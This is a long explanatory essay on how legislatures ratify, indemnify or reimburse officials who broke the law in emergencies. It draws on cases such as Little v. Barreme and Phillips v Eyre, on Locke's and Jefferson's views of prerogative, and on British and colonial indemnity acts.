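# Ex Post Ratification and Acts of Indemnity for Officials Who Exceed Their Legal Authority

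## What does it mean to ratify or indemnify an illegal official act?

Officials facing an emergency sometimes act without legal authority, or against the law, and afterwards ask the legislature to approve what they did or protect them from the consequences. The legislature can ratify the conduct, which means approving it after the fact so that it counts as authorised. It can pass an act of indemnity, which bars lawsuits and prosecutions over the conduct. It can also leave the conduct illegal but pay the official's damages or fine from public funds (reimbursement). All three differ from emergency powers, which a legislature grants before the emergency.

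The mechanics are easiest to see in a small naval case, the Supreme Court's *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During hostilities with France, Congress had banned American trade with French territory. A statute of February 1799 let the President instruct naval commanders to stop suspected American ships at sea and seize any that were sailing to a French port. It left an obvious gap because it did not authorize them to seize ships sailing from one. The executive read the statute to cover those ships too. The secretary of the navy sent commanders a copy with a letter telling them to catch American vessels "bound to or from French ports", including those that used Danish papers as cover.

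On 2 December 1799 Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish*, which was sailing from the French port of Jérémie to St. Thomas. The ship was Danish and carried Danish and neutral cargo. The trial judge returned the ship and cargo but refused damages, because Little had good reason to think the ship was American. The circuit court reversed the refusal of damages because the *Flying Fish* had been leaving a French port, so capturing her on the high seas would have been unlawful even if she had been American.

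The Supreme Court agreed on 27 February 1804. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first leaned the other way. He had thought that, because military men have to obey orders, the injured owner should claim against the government that gave the order, and the two governments could negotiate over it. His colleagues persuaded him that instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass", so Little owed the damages himself.

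Nearly three years later, on 17 January 1807, Congress passed a private act for Little's relief. The one-sentence act directs the Treasury's accounting officers to settle the damages, interest and charges in the case and to pay them from public money. It does not address whether Little had been entitled to seize the ship.

### Four stages

Little committed the breach when he seized the ship. He disclosed it by sending the ship into Boston for a court to examine, which put his conduct before a judge and gave the owner a place to complain. The courts gave judgment on whether he had legal authority, and Congress granted relief more than seven years after the breach.

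Other cases go through the same four stages, though not always in that order. A legislature can grant relief before any court has ruled, in which case there may never be a judgment. An official can also try to avoid disclosure, and if that succeeds, the courts and the legislature have nothing to decide.

*Chaos and Rules* (Oren Gross, 2003) uses *Little* to illustrate the extra-legal measures model, the theory that officials in extreme emergencies may break the law openly and must then submit to public judgment. *Little* is in one respect an odd example, because nothing in Marshall's opinion suggests that Captain Little knew he was breaking the law. The executive had stretched a statute, and he did as he was told. The case is therefore good evidence of how the law treats such an official, but poor evidence of how people behave when they know they are acting illegally.

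### Why officials need relief

An official needs relief only if he faces legal or professional consequences. In common-law systems (those of England and the countries that took their law from it), the traditional starting point is that an official who exceeds his authority is liable as a private person would be. An unauthorised seizure is a trespass, an unauthorised detention is false imprisonment, and the victim can sue whoever did it. Donahue (2025) traces the American version of this rule to English and colonial practice, under which officers were personally answerable for duties defined by law. A breach may also be a crime or a ground for dismissal. Superior orders are often no defence, and they did not protect Little.

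Victims could seldom sue the government instead, because sovereign immunity barred suits against the United States without its consent. The officer was therefore often the only available defendant. Before the Civil War, federal officers who lost in court could petition Congress for a private bill to cover the loss from the Treasury. *Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (Pfander and Hunt, 2010) finds that Congress granted such relief fairly routinely.

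Gross describes a double risk for Captain Little, since the courts might rule against him and Congress might then decline to help. The finding above makes the second risk look smaller than Gross suggests, at least for an officer who had acted in good faith in the line of duty, but it was still real. At New Orleans in 1815, General Andrew Jackson ignored a writ of habeas corpus (a court's order to produce a prisoner and justify the detention) and jailed the judge who had issued it. The court fined him $1,000 for contempt. Jackson paid the fine himself, and Congress took twenty-nine years to repay him with interest.

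Personal liability is weaker now in many places. Under qualified immunity, as *Qualified Immunity and the Right to Petition* defines it, American officials are liable for constitutional violations only where the right at issue was "clearly established".

### Who decides what

Twenty years after Little's case, in *The Apollon* (1824), Justice Joseph Story of the Supreme Court explained how he thought courts and the legislature should divide the work. The captain of a French ship wanted to land his cargo in the United States without paying a new duty of $18 a ton on French vessels, so he anchored in a river in Spanish Florida, near a port that the Spanish authorities were planning. Story recognized that the port was meant for smuggling goods into the United States. The American customs collector at St. Mary's, just across the border, went into Florida and seized the ship.

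Story held that the seizure had no basis in American law. The collector could not enforce United States customs law in Spanish territory, and his suspicions did not excuse him. The Court awarded the captain $8,093.06, including $40 for each of the 175 days his ship lay idle, plus interest.

Story first addressed the argument that the government had to protect its revenue against fraud. He accepted that the executive might properly take measures not authorized by statute to meet a sudden emergency or prevent irreparable harm. If it took that responsibility in justifiable circumstances, "the Legislature will doubtless apply a proper indemnity". The judges' narrower job was to decide whether someone had broken the law and, if so, to see that the injured party got redress.

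This arrangement is attractive because judges need not strain a statute to rescue a well-meaning officer (Story expressly refused to), and legislators can help him without claiming that he had authority. Its weakness is Story's reliance on "doubtless", since he offered no test for when Congress ought to pay and gave the collector no right to insist on it. An officer therefore has to guess whether a future legislature will indemnify him.

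### Ratification, indemnity and reimbursement

When a legislature ratifies an official's illegal act, it approves the act afterward and treats it as if the official had had authority at the time. The act becomes lawful, and the official is no longer liable for it. The victim ordinarily loses his claim as well, since it rested on the lack of authority, though the legislature can write an exception for it into the statute. An old common-law rule about seizures works in much the same way. As the Supreme Court stated it in *Gelston v. Hoyt* (1818), anyone could seize property as forfeit to the government at his own peril, but he was justified if the government then adopted the seizure and a court condemned the property.

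An act of indemnity is a statute that bars or ends legal proceedings for a breach of the law. Some such acts also declare the breach lawful. Either way, the act protects the official from the proceedings it covers, so the declaration matters little to him. It matters more to everyone else, because an act that only bars proceedings leaves open whether the next official may do the same thing. The victim of the breach cannot have the complaint heard in court.

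When an official is reimbursed, as Little was, the finding of illegality stands and the victim keeps the award, but the public bears the cost instead of the official.

Scholars use these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Pfander and Hunt call Little's relief "indemnification", while Gross treats it as a ratification, although he accepts that Congress did not mean to make the seizure lawful. Gross says that whether ratification legalises an act or merely excuses the person who did it depends on the ratification. That seems right, so one has to read what the legislature enacted to know its effect. Story's "proper indemnity" most naturally means reimbursement, since he immediately went on to insist that the victim be paid.

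Relief must also take the form of a statute to bind a court. An English judgment reprinted in *Records of Judicial Cases (1884-1935)* states that a resolution of the House of Commons "cannot alter the law". An official cannot plead a vote of thanks from one chamber as a defence, though it may greatly improve his reputation.

Parliament has also passed acts of indemnity for routine purposes, and these have little in common with the emergency indemnities beyond the name. A written answer in Hansard (1974), the record of parliamentary debates, lists eleven passed since 1945 for the benefit of members of either House. Nine dealt with people who had sat in the Commons while disqualified, among them a priest of the Church of Ireland. Two covered ministers and others after regulations were not properly laid before Parliament. The government believed that none of these breaches was deliberate. Since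 1957, an order of the House has been enough to cure a technical disqualification.

### Other ways to escape the consequences

Legislative relief is easy to confuse with other relief an official may receive, such as a pardon. A pardon comes from the executive and lifts criminal punishment. It does not normally affect a private claim for damages, so it would not have helped Little. It also needs no vote, so a president who ordered a breach can, where the pardon power reaches it, pardon the subordinate who carried it out without the legislature having to consider whether the order was right.

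A decision not to prosecute is weaker still. The prosecutor's successor can often reverse it until the time limit for bringing charges runs out, and it doesn't stop the victim from suing.

An accused person who pleads necessity argues in court that breaking the law was the only way to prevent a greater harm. Legal systems differ over how far they allow this defence, and many keep it narrow. An official who uses it is claiming that the law, properly understood, already excused or permitted what he did, and a court decides whether he is right. If he asks politicians for indemnity instead, he can concede that the law did neither.

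Advance authorisation grants legal power before the emergency, so an official who acts within it breaks no law and needs no forgiveness. If the statute of 1799 had covered ships leaving French ports, Little could lawfully have stopped an American one, and his case would have depended on whether an honest mistake about the ship's nationality excused him. A legislature can also protect officers in advance without widening their powers. Under the customs law in *The Apollon*, nobody could sue an officer over a seizure that failed in court if the judge certified that there had been reasonable cause for it, but the collector at St. Mary's had no such certificate.

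| Device | Who decides | Status of the act | Official's liability | Victim's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Legislature, afterwards | Lawful, as if authorised at the time | Ends | Usually ends |
| Act of indemnity | Legislature, usually afterwards | Depends on the wording | Courts cannot enforce it | Blocked |
| Reimbursement | Legislature, afterwards | Still illegal | Remains, but the public pays | Stands |
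| Pardon | Executive | Not made lawful | Criminal punishment ends | Normally stands |
| Decision not to prosecute | Prosecutor | Undecided | Charges may return | Stands |
| Necessity | Court | Justified or excused, if the defence succeeds | Ends for that charge or claim | Depends on the jurisdiction |
| Advance authorisation | Legislature, beforehand | Lawful | None, within the power granted | None for lack of authority |

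### Retroactive relief and the victim

Ratification and indemnity both change the legal consequences of past acts, but constitutional bans on *ex post facto* laws do not prohibit them. The United States Constitution, for example, bans laws that make conduct criminal after the fact or increase the punishment for it. The main reason for such bans is that nobody can obey a rule that does not exist yet. When a legislature ratifies or indemnifies an illegal official act, the rule already existed and the official broke it. The legislature spares him the consequences and punishes nobody for conduct that was innocent at the time.

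The victim, by contrast, may have had a good claim that the legislature took away. *Responsible government in the Dominions*, a treatise on the self-governing parts of the British Empire, describes one such litigant from Natal, in southern Africa, after a period of martial law. He tried to take his case to the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for the colonies. It held that Natal's Act of Indemnity was conclusive and ordered him to pay the Attorney-General's costs for having brought the matter back in that form. In another Natal case, in 1907, the Privy Council explained that it could decide only whether the colony's act applied, not whether the act was wise or fair.

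Early American law offered a possible basis for objecting to indemnity acts. *Digest of Decisions*, a summary of early cases, gives the rule of *Vanhorne's Lessee v. Dorrance* that a legislature may not take a right from one citizen and vest it in another without full compensation. Applying that rule to indemnity acts requires an analogy between a claim for damages and a title to property, which a court might reject. Even without the analogy, it is unfair for a legislature to cancel the claim of someone an official injured for the public's benefit, because the injured person then bears a loss that the public should bear. A legislature can avoid this by paying compensation when it grants the indemnity, or by doing what Congress did for Little and letting the judgment stand.

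## Why did Locke and Jefferson accept that officials might break the law?

A legislature has reason to forgive an illegal act only if an official can break the law and still deserve help. The English philosopher John Locke thought an official could. In chapter 14 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he defends what he calls prerogative, the executive's power to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. Thomas Jefferson, the third President of the United States, used a similar argument to defend his own actions and those of his officers. Unlike Locke, he thought the official then had to ask the country for its approval.

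### Locke's argument

Locke starts from a government in which one body makes the laws and someone else, usually a king, carries them out. Legislators cannot foresee everything the community will need, they are not always in session, and there are usually too many of them to act quickly. So where the law gives no direction, Locke thinks the executive has a right under natural law (the moral law that binds people even if no government has enacted it) to use his power for the good of society. This right lasts until the legislature can conveniently meet and deal with the matter.

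Locke then argues that the executive may go beyond filling gaps and sometimes act against a law that does apply, because even a sensible law can do harm if officials always apply it rigidly. In his example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but when the house next door is burning, pulling his down may be the way to stop the fire. Locke thinks the law should then give way to a more fundamental one, that government should preserve all the members of society as far as it can. People set up governments to protect themselves, so it would make no sense for a rule about property to stop officials from saving them.

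Locke adds that an action that breaks the law may deserve "reward and pardon", and he gives the ruler the power to pardon the person who took it. This is the closest the chapter comes to an act of indemnity, but the ruler is forgiving a subject. Locke describes no procedure for a legislature to forgive the ruler, presumably because he thinks a ruler who used prerogative properly did nothing that needs forgiving. He also doesn't say in the chapter whether anyone should compensate the man who lost his house.

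The ruler's purpose limits what he may do. De Wilde (2010), in *Locke and the State of Exception*, illustrates this with an earlier passage about an army. A commander may put a soldier to death for refusing to march up to the mouth of a cannon, but he may not take the soldier's money, because obedience helps to preserve everyone and taking his money does not. De Wilde infers that an executive may set aside only laws that hinder the response to an emergency.

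Still, Locke does not confine prerogative to emergencies. He includes the king's power to decide when and where Parliament meets, and to correct the number of representatives, against old custom, when the proportions have become unfair. De Wilde concludes that Locke turned an exceptional power into a more or less normal instrument of government, which seems a fair criticism. If prerogative covers routine matters as well as emergencies, it is hard to say when a ruler has claimed it too often.

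### Silence and the "appeal to heaven"

Locke thinks the people judge whether a ruler has used prerogative well, and that they mostly show their approval by not objecting. They seldom question the power while the ruler uses it tolerably well for their good and "not manifestly against it". In section 164 he even says that prerogative is nothing but the people permitting their rulers to act on their own judgment for the public good, sometimes even against the law, and acquiescing afterwards. If a dispute arises, Locke expects that asking whether the ruler's conduct tends to help or hurt the people will easily settle it.

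That is too optimistic, because people disagree about whether emergency measures did any good, and the ruler often holds the information needed to find out. The standard is also generous to rulers, since one whose conduct is merely doubtful has not acted "manifestly" against the people's good. De Wilde finds a stricter test in section 158, where Locke says that the people will accept what a ruler does manifestly *for* their good. He connects this to the medieval doctrine of evident necessity, under which a king could raise an extraordinary tax if the need for it was beyond dispute. Locke does not say which standard applies when the benefit is unclear, though the first would excuse the ruler and the second would not.

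Locke recognized that a ruler might abuse prerogative. In his account of history, early governments ran almost entirely on it, because rulers watched over small communities much as fathers watch over families. Then weak princes used the power for their own ends, and the people passed laws to limit it. Locke insists that these laws took nothing from the prince, who had never had a right to harm anyone. He also repeats an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty. The people let a good king do as he pleases, and a worse successor cites his actions as precedent. Locke replies that the people allowed the power only for their own good, so the successor inherits no right to use it against them. He is right, but his argument offers little protection against a successor who rejects it and commands the army.

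Parliament may be unable to help either, because it depends on the king to summon it. Between the two, Locke says, "there can be no judge on earth", and the people's only remedy is to "appeal to heaven". He means resistance, by force if necessary, with God as the final judge of whether the cause was just. De Wilde links the phrase to the last chapter of the treatise, where a ruler who uses force without right puts himself in a state of war with the people and they may defend themselves. Locke denied that this would lead to constant disorder, because he thought people do not rise up until the harm is so great that the majority feel it and are weary of it.

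This leaves the people few options between silence and revolt. They can pass a law to limit the ruler in future, but Locke offers them no ordinary way to pass judgment on what the ruler has already done. Schönegger and Sætra (2023), in *Locke on Prerogative*, add that it is very hard for the people to know when resistance is justified. An ordinary person who sees soldiers seizing property may not know whether there was a real danger.

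### Is prerogative a legal power?

Scholars disagree about whether Locke's ruler acts inside or outside the constitution when he breaks a statute. This matters for ratification because, if the constitution itself allows the breach, the legislature has nothing to approve or forgive.

De Wilde names Clement Fatovic and Ross Corbett as defenders of the view that prerogative lies outside the constitution. Locke's wording offers good evidence for this view. He says the executive holds the power "by the common law of nature" and calls it the power of doing public good "without a rule". But he also says that prerogative consists in the people's permission and that they may define it by law. A power that the people grant and can narrow does not look like one the ruler simply has by nature.

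David Weaver and Lee Ward hold that the constitution authorises the executive to step outside the law. Their reading makes better sense of the passages about permission, and of the example of summoning Parliament, which was a routine part of English government. It fits section 168 less well, because one would expect a constitutional power to come with an institution that can judge when the ruler has exceeded it, and Locke says there may be none. A defender can answer that a limit may be real even if nobody can enforce it, though such a limit would mainly restrain rulers already inclined to respect it.

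Other readers think that the chapter contradicts the rest of the book, where Locke makes the legislature supreme and treats settled law as the remedy for arbitrary rule. Schönegger and Sætra quote Robert Faulkner's judgment that prerogative is "at odds with Locke's elevation of law and legislature". David Dyzenhaus, a legal theorist, complains of a "profound normative instability", because Locke leaves it unclear whether the power is natural or constitutional. The contradiction is smaller than it first appears. Locke does write that tyranny begins wherever law ends, but he adds a condition, which Gross quotes: "if the Law be transgressed to another's harm". A ruler who breaks the law for the people's good is not a tyrant by that definition. (The man whose house came down might want to argue about "another's harm".)

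Schönegger and Sætra do not think Locke contradicts himself. They argue that scholars have played down prerogative to claim him as an ancestor of libertarianism or democracy. In their reading, which takes the chapter on prerogative seriously, Locke defends an exceedingly strong executive restrained only by the public good, and is much closer to Thomas Hobbes than people usually suppose. They are right that the chapter is no afterthought, but they underrate section 163, where Locke says that the people do the ruler no wrong when they limit his prerogative by law. The charge of inconsistency is strongest here, because Locke does not explain whether the ruler may break the limiting law too. If he may, the limit is worth little; otherwise, there is at least one kind of law that prerogative cannot override, and Locke should have said so.

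De Wilde thinks the argument over the constitution misses the point, because Locke looked for the limits of prerogative mainly in natural law. This reading fits section 159 best, since statutes there give way to the "fundamental law of nature and government" and not to the ruler's will. The ruler who pulls down the house breaks a statute but obeys a higher law. De Wilde concedes that these limits are soft, because no judge can enforce them. A government can also exploit them by demanding trust from its critics or by insisting that necessity left it no choice. He thinks the Bush administration did both after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

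### Jefferson's version

Jefferson faced the problem in office. France had recovered the Louisiana territory from Spain in 1800, and he sent diplomats to buy New Orleans and, if possible, some of the Floridas. Napoleon offered to sell all of Louisiana. The diplomats had no authority to accept, but did so on 30 April 1803, for $15 million, more than the annual federal budget. The purchase roughly doubled the size of the country. The Constitution did not expressly allow the federal government to acquire foreign territory, and Jefferson had always insisted on reading federal powers narrowly.

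Jefferson set out his solution that August in his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Breckinridge*, addressed to the Kentucky senator who led his party on the Senate floor. He wrote that the executive had "done an act beyond the Constitution". He thought Congress should ratify the treaty and pay for the land, then ask the nation for a constitutional amendment approving what it had not authorised. Only the nation could approve the purchase, because Congress had no more power than the President to add foreign territory to the Union. Members who voted for the purchase would therefore be "risking themselves" as well.

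Jefferson compared himself to a guardian who spends a child's money on a valuable piece of neighbouring land. When the child comes of age, the guardian explains that he did it for the child's good and claims no right to bind him. The child may disown the purchase, in which case the guardian must "get out of the scrape" as best he can. Jefferson expected the nation to pass an "act of indemnity" instead, and thought this would strengthen the Constitution by "more strongly marking out its lines". The reasoning is that people can't forgive an official for exceeding a limit without agreeing that the limit exists. If everyone had pretended that the Constitution allowed the Louisiana Purchase, the limit would have disappeared.

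Jefferson was suspicious of executive power, but he was willing to defend illegal acts by officials because he preferred an occasional breach of the law to sweeping permanent powers. As Gross explains, drawing on the legal scholar Abraham Sofaer, a government that could never break the law would need such powers to meet every possible emergency.

Jefferson applied the same idea to subordinates in 1807. Aaron Burr, his former Vice President, was suspected of conspiracy in the West, and General James Wilkinson had seized alleged conspirators in New Orleans. Wilkinson sent them to the seat of government, although the law entitled them to a trial in the territory. In *To Governor William C. C. Claiborne*, a letter of 3 February, Jefferson told the territory's governor that on great occasions every good officer must be ready to risk himself by going beyond the strict line of law. The officer's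 motives would justify him as far as he had any discretion, if he did not indulge "private feelings".

Jefferson gave the fullest statement of this view in 1810, after leaving office, when John B. Colvin asked him whether officers of high trust sometimes have a duty to assume powers beyond the law. In *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, he replied that obeying the written law is a high duty but saving the country is a higher one, since a country that perishes loses its laws too. He gave examples from the Revolutionary War. George Washington turned his cannon on a citizen's house at Germantown and levelled the suburbs during the siege of Yorktown. The governor of Virginia took horses, provisions and men by force to keep the army together.

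Jefferson then imagined a harder case. Suppose that in 1805 the President had learned that he could buy the Floridas at a reasonable price, but Congress had not appropriated the money and would not meet for three weeks. Jefferson thought that the short delay and respect for law were strong reasons to wait. But if the President knew that a congressman such as John Randolph would drag out the debate until spring, by which time the seller would have changed his mind, Jefferson thought the President should buy the land and trust the country to forgive him.

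Jefferson's Florida example is more permissive than it looks. Jeremy Bailey, introducing the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, observes that the example no longer seems to be about self-preservation. The United States would have survived without the Floridas. The example also drops one of Locke's main reasons for prerogative, that the legislature may not be sitting when action is needed. Here Congress would be in session, and the President would act first because he expected one member, Randolph, to use the rules to delay a vote. An official who may bypass the legislature whenever he expects it to obstruct him has very wide power.

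Elsewhere in the letter Jefferson is stricter. He excludes people with "petty duties", where little is at stake and there is time to act legally, because setting an example of lawbreaking does more harm than following an imperfect law. Officers with great responsibilities must decide for themselves where the line falls, at their own risk, and those who judge an officer must put themselves in his place. Jefferson, in Washington, knew that no British fleet was coming to New Orleans and that Burr's band was finished before it reached the Mississippi. Wilkinson did not know this and could act only on what he had heard. Judging an officer by the information he had is reasonable, but it does nothing for the prisoners who lost their right to a local trial because that information was wrong.

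Together, Jefferson's letters require a great occasion, a public purpose, and an official who admits what he did and submits to the country's judgment. Jefferson never lists these conditions. Gross counts three, treating the admission as part of seeking approval. Bailey notes that Jefferson claims no constitutional basis for the power and instead expects the officer to admit what he did and accept judgment from Congress or the people.

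Similar ideas were common among Jefferson's contemporaries. James Madison denied that the convention which drafted the Constitution had exceeded its powers, but he added in *The Federalist* that even if it had, the people should adopt its proposal if it would make them happy. According to a study by Lucius Wilmerding that Gross cites, when the House of Representatives debated Wilkinson's conduct in 1807, members of all parties practically agreed that some emergencies could justify an illegal suspension of habeas corpus.

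### Did Jefferson follow his own rule?

Jefferson did not follow this approach over Louisiana. On 7 September 1803, less than four weeks after he wrote to Breckinridge, he said in his *Letter to Wilson Carey Nicholas* that he would "acquiesce with satisfaction" if his friends thought differently. He trusted the good sense of the country to correct "the evil of construction" when it produced ill effects. By construction he meant reading the Constitution broadly enough to cover what the government wanted to do, which the amendment would have avoided. Congress supported the purchase, but the nation never adopted an amendment to approve it.

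He also kept his admission largely to himself. Gross acknowledges the objection that Jefferson called the purchase unconstitutional in a private letter when his own standard required him to say so in public. Jefferson did announce the purchase in Washington on 4 July 1803, and the letter went to Breckinridge, who would help steer the matter through the Senate. The objection is still a good one, because Jefferson had not told the public that he believed he had no power to buy Louisiana. If he was the public's guardian, he had not really given his ward the chance to disown him.

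Jefferson behaved better in 1807, when the British frigate *Leopard* attacked an American ship, the *Chesapeake*, while Congress was in recess. War seemed likely, and the country's magazines were short of some military supplies. Jefferson bought them even though Congress had not appropriated the money. He then told Congress what he had done, explaining that to wait for legal sanction "would have lost occasions which might not be retrieved". He asked the members to approve what they would have thought important themselves had they been assembled. They did, and Wilmerding found that the parties generally agreed with his position.

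This purchase is the clearest case of Jefferson following his own theory. It was also an easy case, because the supplies were for a danger that everyone could see, the legislature really was absent, and the purchase took nothing from a private owner who might have sued. Jefferson could therefore be fairly confident that the legislature would approve when he asked.

Other officials could be much less sure of relief. President Madison refused to approve Andrew Jackson's defiance of the court at New Orleans, and Gross takes the refusal as a sign that "great occasions" were supposed to be rare. Congress took twenty-nine years to repay Jackson's fine, and by then he had served two full terms as President. If a national hero had to wait that long, an obscure officer could hardly count on quick repayment. The thousand-dollar fine did not ruin Jackson, but a larger judgment could have ruined a poorer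 man long before Congress helped him.

### Presumed approval and requested approval

According to Gross, the public's consent in Locke is implicit, general and given before the act, whereas Jefferson wanted explicit approval of a particular act afterwards. Locke's words fit this contrast a little less well than Gross suggests, because Locke speaks of the people acquiescing in an act "when so done". But people can acquiesce by doing nothing, even without knowing what happened. Locke's ruler need not tell them that he broke the law, and if they object, they must organise against him themselves.

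Jefferson requires the official to say what he did and ask for approval, and the official remains liable until he gets it. Twenty-nine years without action from Congress could count as consent to what Jackson did under Locke's rule, but under Jefferson's it meant that Congress had not yet approved his conduct and he had not been reimbursed.

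## How did British acts of indemnity work?

In September 1766 the government of Lord Chatham (William Pitt the elder) stopped exports of wheat and flour by royal proclamation. The harvest had been poor, bread was expensive and people were rioting over food. Parliament was not sitting, because ministers had just postponed its next meeting until November. No statute gave the government the power to stop exports, and the corn laws still allowed them at the prices of the time. Unlike the official Jefferson had in mind, some ministers then denied that there was anything to forgive.

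When Parliament met, Chatham and his Lord Chancellor, Lord Camden, argued that necessity had made the embargo lawful. Camden called it at worst a "forty days' tyranny". Their opponents objected to this argument, though few objected to the embargo itself. The Bill of Rights of 1689 had barred the Crown from suspending laws without Parliament's consent. If ministers could suspend laws whenever they judged it necessary, the Crown would regain much of that power.

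The opponents prevailed, and Parliament passed an act of indemnity whose preamble conceded that the law did not justify the embargo. The act protected both those who had advised the embargo and those who had enforced it, so ministers who had insisted that they acted legally accepted protection from liability. Parliament excused a useful act and left the limit on the Crown's power clearer than before. Jefferson later hoped for much the same outcome over the Louisiana Purchase.

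### The act after the Gordon Riots

Parliament used similar language in 1780, after the Gordon Riots. An anti-Catholic crowd gathered outside Parliament on 2 June, and over the following days rioters attacked the chapels of foreign ambassadors, burned Newgate and other prisons, and freed the prisoners. Soldiers killed more than 200 people before the riots ended. The act protected the magistrates "and others" who had restored order. *Indemnification of suppressors of the Gordon Riots* reprints it in full.

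In the preamble, Parliament admitted that these people had done things which "cannot be justified by the strict forms of law", but said the acts were necessary to save lives and property and therefore ought to be "justified by act of parliament". The phrase "strict forms" softens the admission by making the breaches sound like errors of procedure, when some of them may have been unlawful killings. Parliament did not list the acts or name anyone who had committed them.

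The rest of the act cancelled all lawsuits and prosecutions over these actions, along with any judgments that courts had already given. It freed the people concerned from claims by the King and by everyone else. It did not declare their conduct lawful, so the act was one of indemnity, though its preamble leaned towards ratification.

The act protected only what was done before 24 June to suppress the riots and restore the peace. A magistrate who had used the disorder to settle a private quarrel could not easily have shown that he acted for that purpose. A defendant who was sued had to put the facts in evidence as well as the statute, which gave the court a chance to hear what he had done. But a claimant who lost had to pay double costs, which would have deterred many people with good claims, and the act gave the injured no compensation.

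### Habeas corpus and Dicey's cautious official

Later indemnities dealt with detention. During the wars with revolutionary France, Parliament several times suspended habeas corpus for people suspected of treason. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey (1915) explains in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* that a prisoner could not insist on a trial or release during a suspension, but an unlawful arrest remained unlawful. Once the suspension ended, the prisoner could sue the people who had arrested him.

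Parliament therefore passed an act in 1801 to protect those who had arrested and detained suspects since February 1793. It passed another in 1818, after suspending habeas corpus the year before. The second act was controversial. Hansard lists petitions to the Commons that February complaining of how the suspension had worked, and on 5 March some peers entered a formal protest against the bill as it finished its passage through the Lords.

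Dicey thought that officials who relied on such acts still had reason to be careful. An official cannot know that Parliament will help him, because relief is "prospective and uncertain" and the public may turn against him if it suspects that he grossly abused his powers. He also cannot know how much an act will cover. The act of 1801 protected people for apprehending, imprisoning or detaining suspects. It would have excused an irregular arrest, but Dicey thought that an official who extorted money from a prisoner, or treated one with reckless cruelty, could still have faced punishment. A prudent official would therefore stay as close to the law as he could, even when he had to exceed it.

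Officers who acted under martial law had more reason to fear a narrow indemnity than a refusal to grant one. *Responsible government in the Dominions*, by the constitutional scholar A. B. Keith, advises such officers to obtain an indemnity, since otherwise a judge may decide "in cold blood long after the events" whether their conduct was necessary. But the book adds that colonies "invariably" passed such acts after martial law. An officer who knew this history could expect an act of some kind, so his main worry would be that it might not cover what he had done. That worry can restrain officials only if legislatures keep their indemnities narrow.

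### Governor Eyre and the Jamaican act

On 11 October 1865 a crowd attacked the courthouse at Morant Bay, in eastern Jamaica, and killed the parish's chief magistrate and others. The governor, Edward John Eyre, proclaimed martial law over the county of Surrey, except for Kingston. His forces met little resistance, but a royal commission later found that they had killed 439 people, flogged at least 600 and burned about 1,000 houses. *Edward John Eyre and the Conflict of Laws* (Handford, 2008) quotes a report by a Lieutenant Adcock, who burned seven houses without seeing a rebel. That evening he received 67 prisoners and "disposed of" as many as he could, until he was "too tired to continue after dark".

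Eyre also ordered the arrest of George William Gordon, a member of the colony's Assembly who had often criticised him. Gordon was in Kingston, where martial law did not apply. Eyre sent him by ship to Morant Bay, where a court-martial convicted him and soldiers hanged him.

The legislature opened on 7 November, and the government gave notice of an indemnity bill that day. Eyre assented to it on 10 November. According to COVE's *Civil suit against Edward John Eyre nullified*, martial law lasted until 13 November. The act covered everything done to suppress the rebellion while martial law continued, so its wording also protected soldiers for what they might do in the three days after Eyre's assent.

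The Assembly that indemnified Eyre also did not represent the people who had suffered. In *Phillips v Eyre*, a study of the litigation, Frost reports that only 1,903 people in a population of 436,807 could vote for the Assembly in 1864. Almost none of the former slaves or their descendants could vote. The indemnity therefore only confirmed that the planters approved of what Eyre did.

Eyre later relied on the act in court, and *Phillips v Eyre*, decided by the Court of Queen's Bench, prints its full text. The opening clause, which looks conventional, cancels civil and criminal proceedings against people who acted in good faith to crush the rebellion. The next clause goes further. It indemnifies Eyre by name and everyone who acted under his authority, and it mentions good faith only as an alternative ground for protecting others. It also confirms their acts and makes them lawful, so the statute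 ratified the breaches as well as barring proceedings.

The last clause was the most damaging because it let the governor of the day settle any doubt about whether conduct had the governor's authority or was in good faith. He could declare in writing that it met either requirement, and his declaration was "conclusive evidence", so no court could question it. Eyre was still governor when the statute passed, and nothing in these clauses prevented him from certifying his own conduct.

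The British government let the indemnity stand, although it disallowed a separate Jamaican act on martial law. In England, a group of politicians and thinkers including John Stuart Mill tried to have Eyre prosecuted for murder, but a grand jury refused to indict him in 1868. That left a civil suit against Eyre by Alexander Phillips, a Jamaican, for assault, false imprisonment and the loss of his goods. Phillips said that Eyre's men had seized him at his house on 24 October 1865, handcuffed him, put him aboard the *Wolverine*, taken him to Morant Bay and flogged him.

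Phillips argued that the indemnity could not protect Eyre because it had needed Eyre's own assent to become law. On 29 January 1869 the Court of Queen's Bench rejected this argument, holding that a governor could lawfully assent to a measure in which he had a personal interest. It also held that the English courts would not revive Phillips's claim, because Jamaican law had extinguished it before he sued in England.

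Seven judges of the Exchequer Chamber, a court of appeal, agreed in 1870. As Handford sets out, Mr Justice Willes held that someone could sue in England over a wrong committed abroad only if English law would have allowed a claim had it happened in England, and the act was not justifiable under the law of the place where it happened. The indemnity had made Eyre's conduct lawful in Jamaica, so Phillips's claim failed the second condition. Willes accepted that laws should normally deal with the future, but he thought ordinary laws cannot provide for every emergency and that enforcing them afterwards might sometimes be unjust. His reasoning is close to Locke's case for prerogative.

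We learn less about Eyre from the case than we might expect, because both courts decided it on the written pleadings. No jury heard why Eyre's men had flogged Phillips, or whether anyone honestly thought it would help to end a rebellion. Even if the case had gone to trial, the governor's certificate could have settled those questions. Dyzenhaus's *The Puzzle of Martial Law* examines Dicey's view of martial law in light of these events. Dicey contrasted the Jamaican act with the moderate one of 1801. He was right to, because an official who could count on protection like Eyre's would have had little reason to be cautious.

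### Who decides whether an official acted in good faith?

Legislatures usually keep an indemnity narrow with a good-faith clause, which limits it to acts done honestly for a public purpose. Keith traces the idea to the Irish case of *Wright v. Fitzgerald*, in which a man sued the sheriff who had flogged him during the rebellion of 1798. Keith takes the case to show that an ordinary indemnity does not cover private malice. The Colonial Office followed the same principle in 1867, when it refused to approve a New Zealand act that covered everything done to suppress a Māori rising, whether in good faith or not. After the Boer War, the Cape and Natal limited their indemnities to officers who had acted in good faith.

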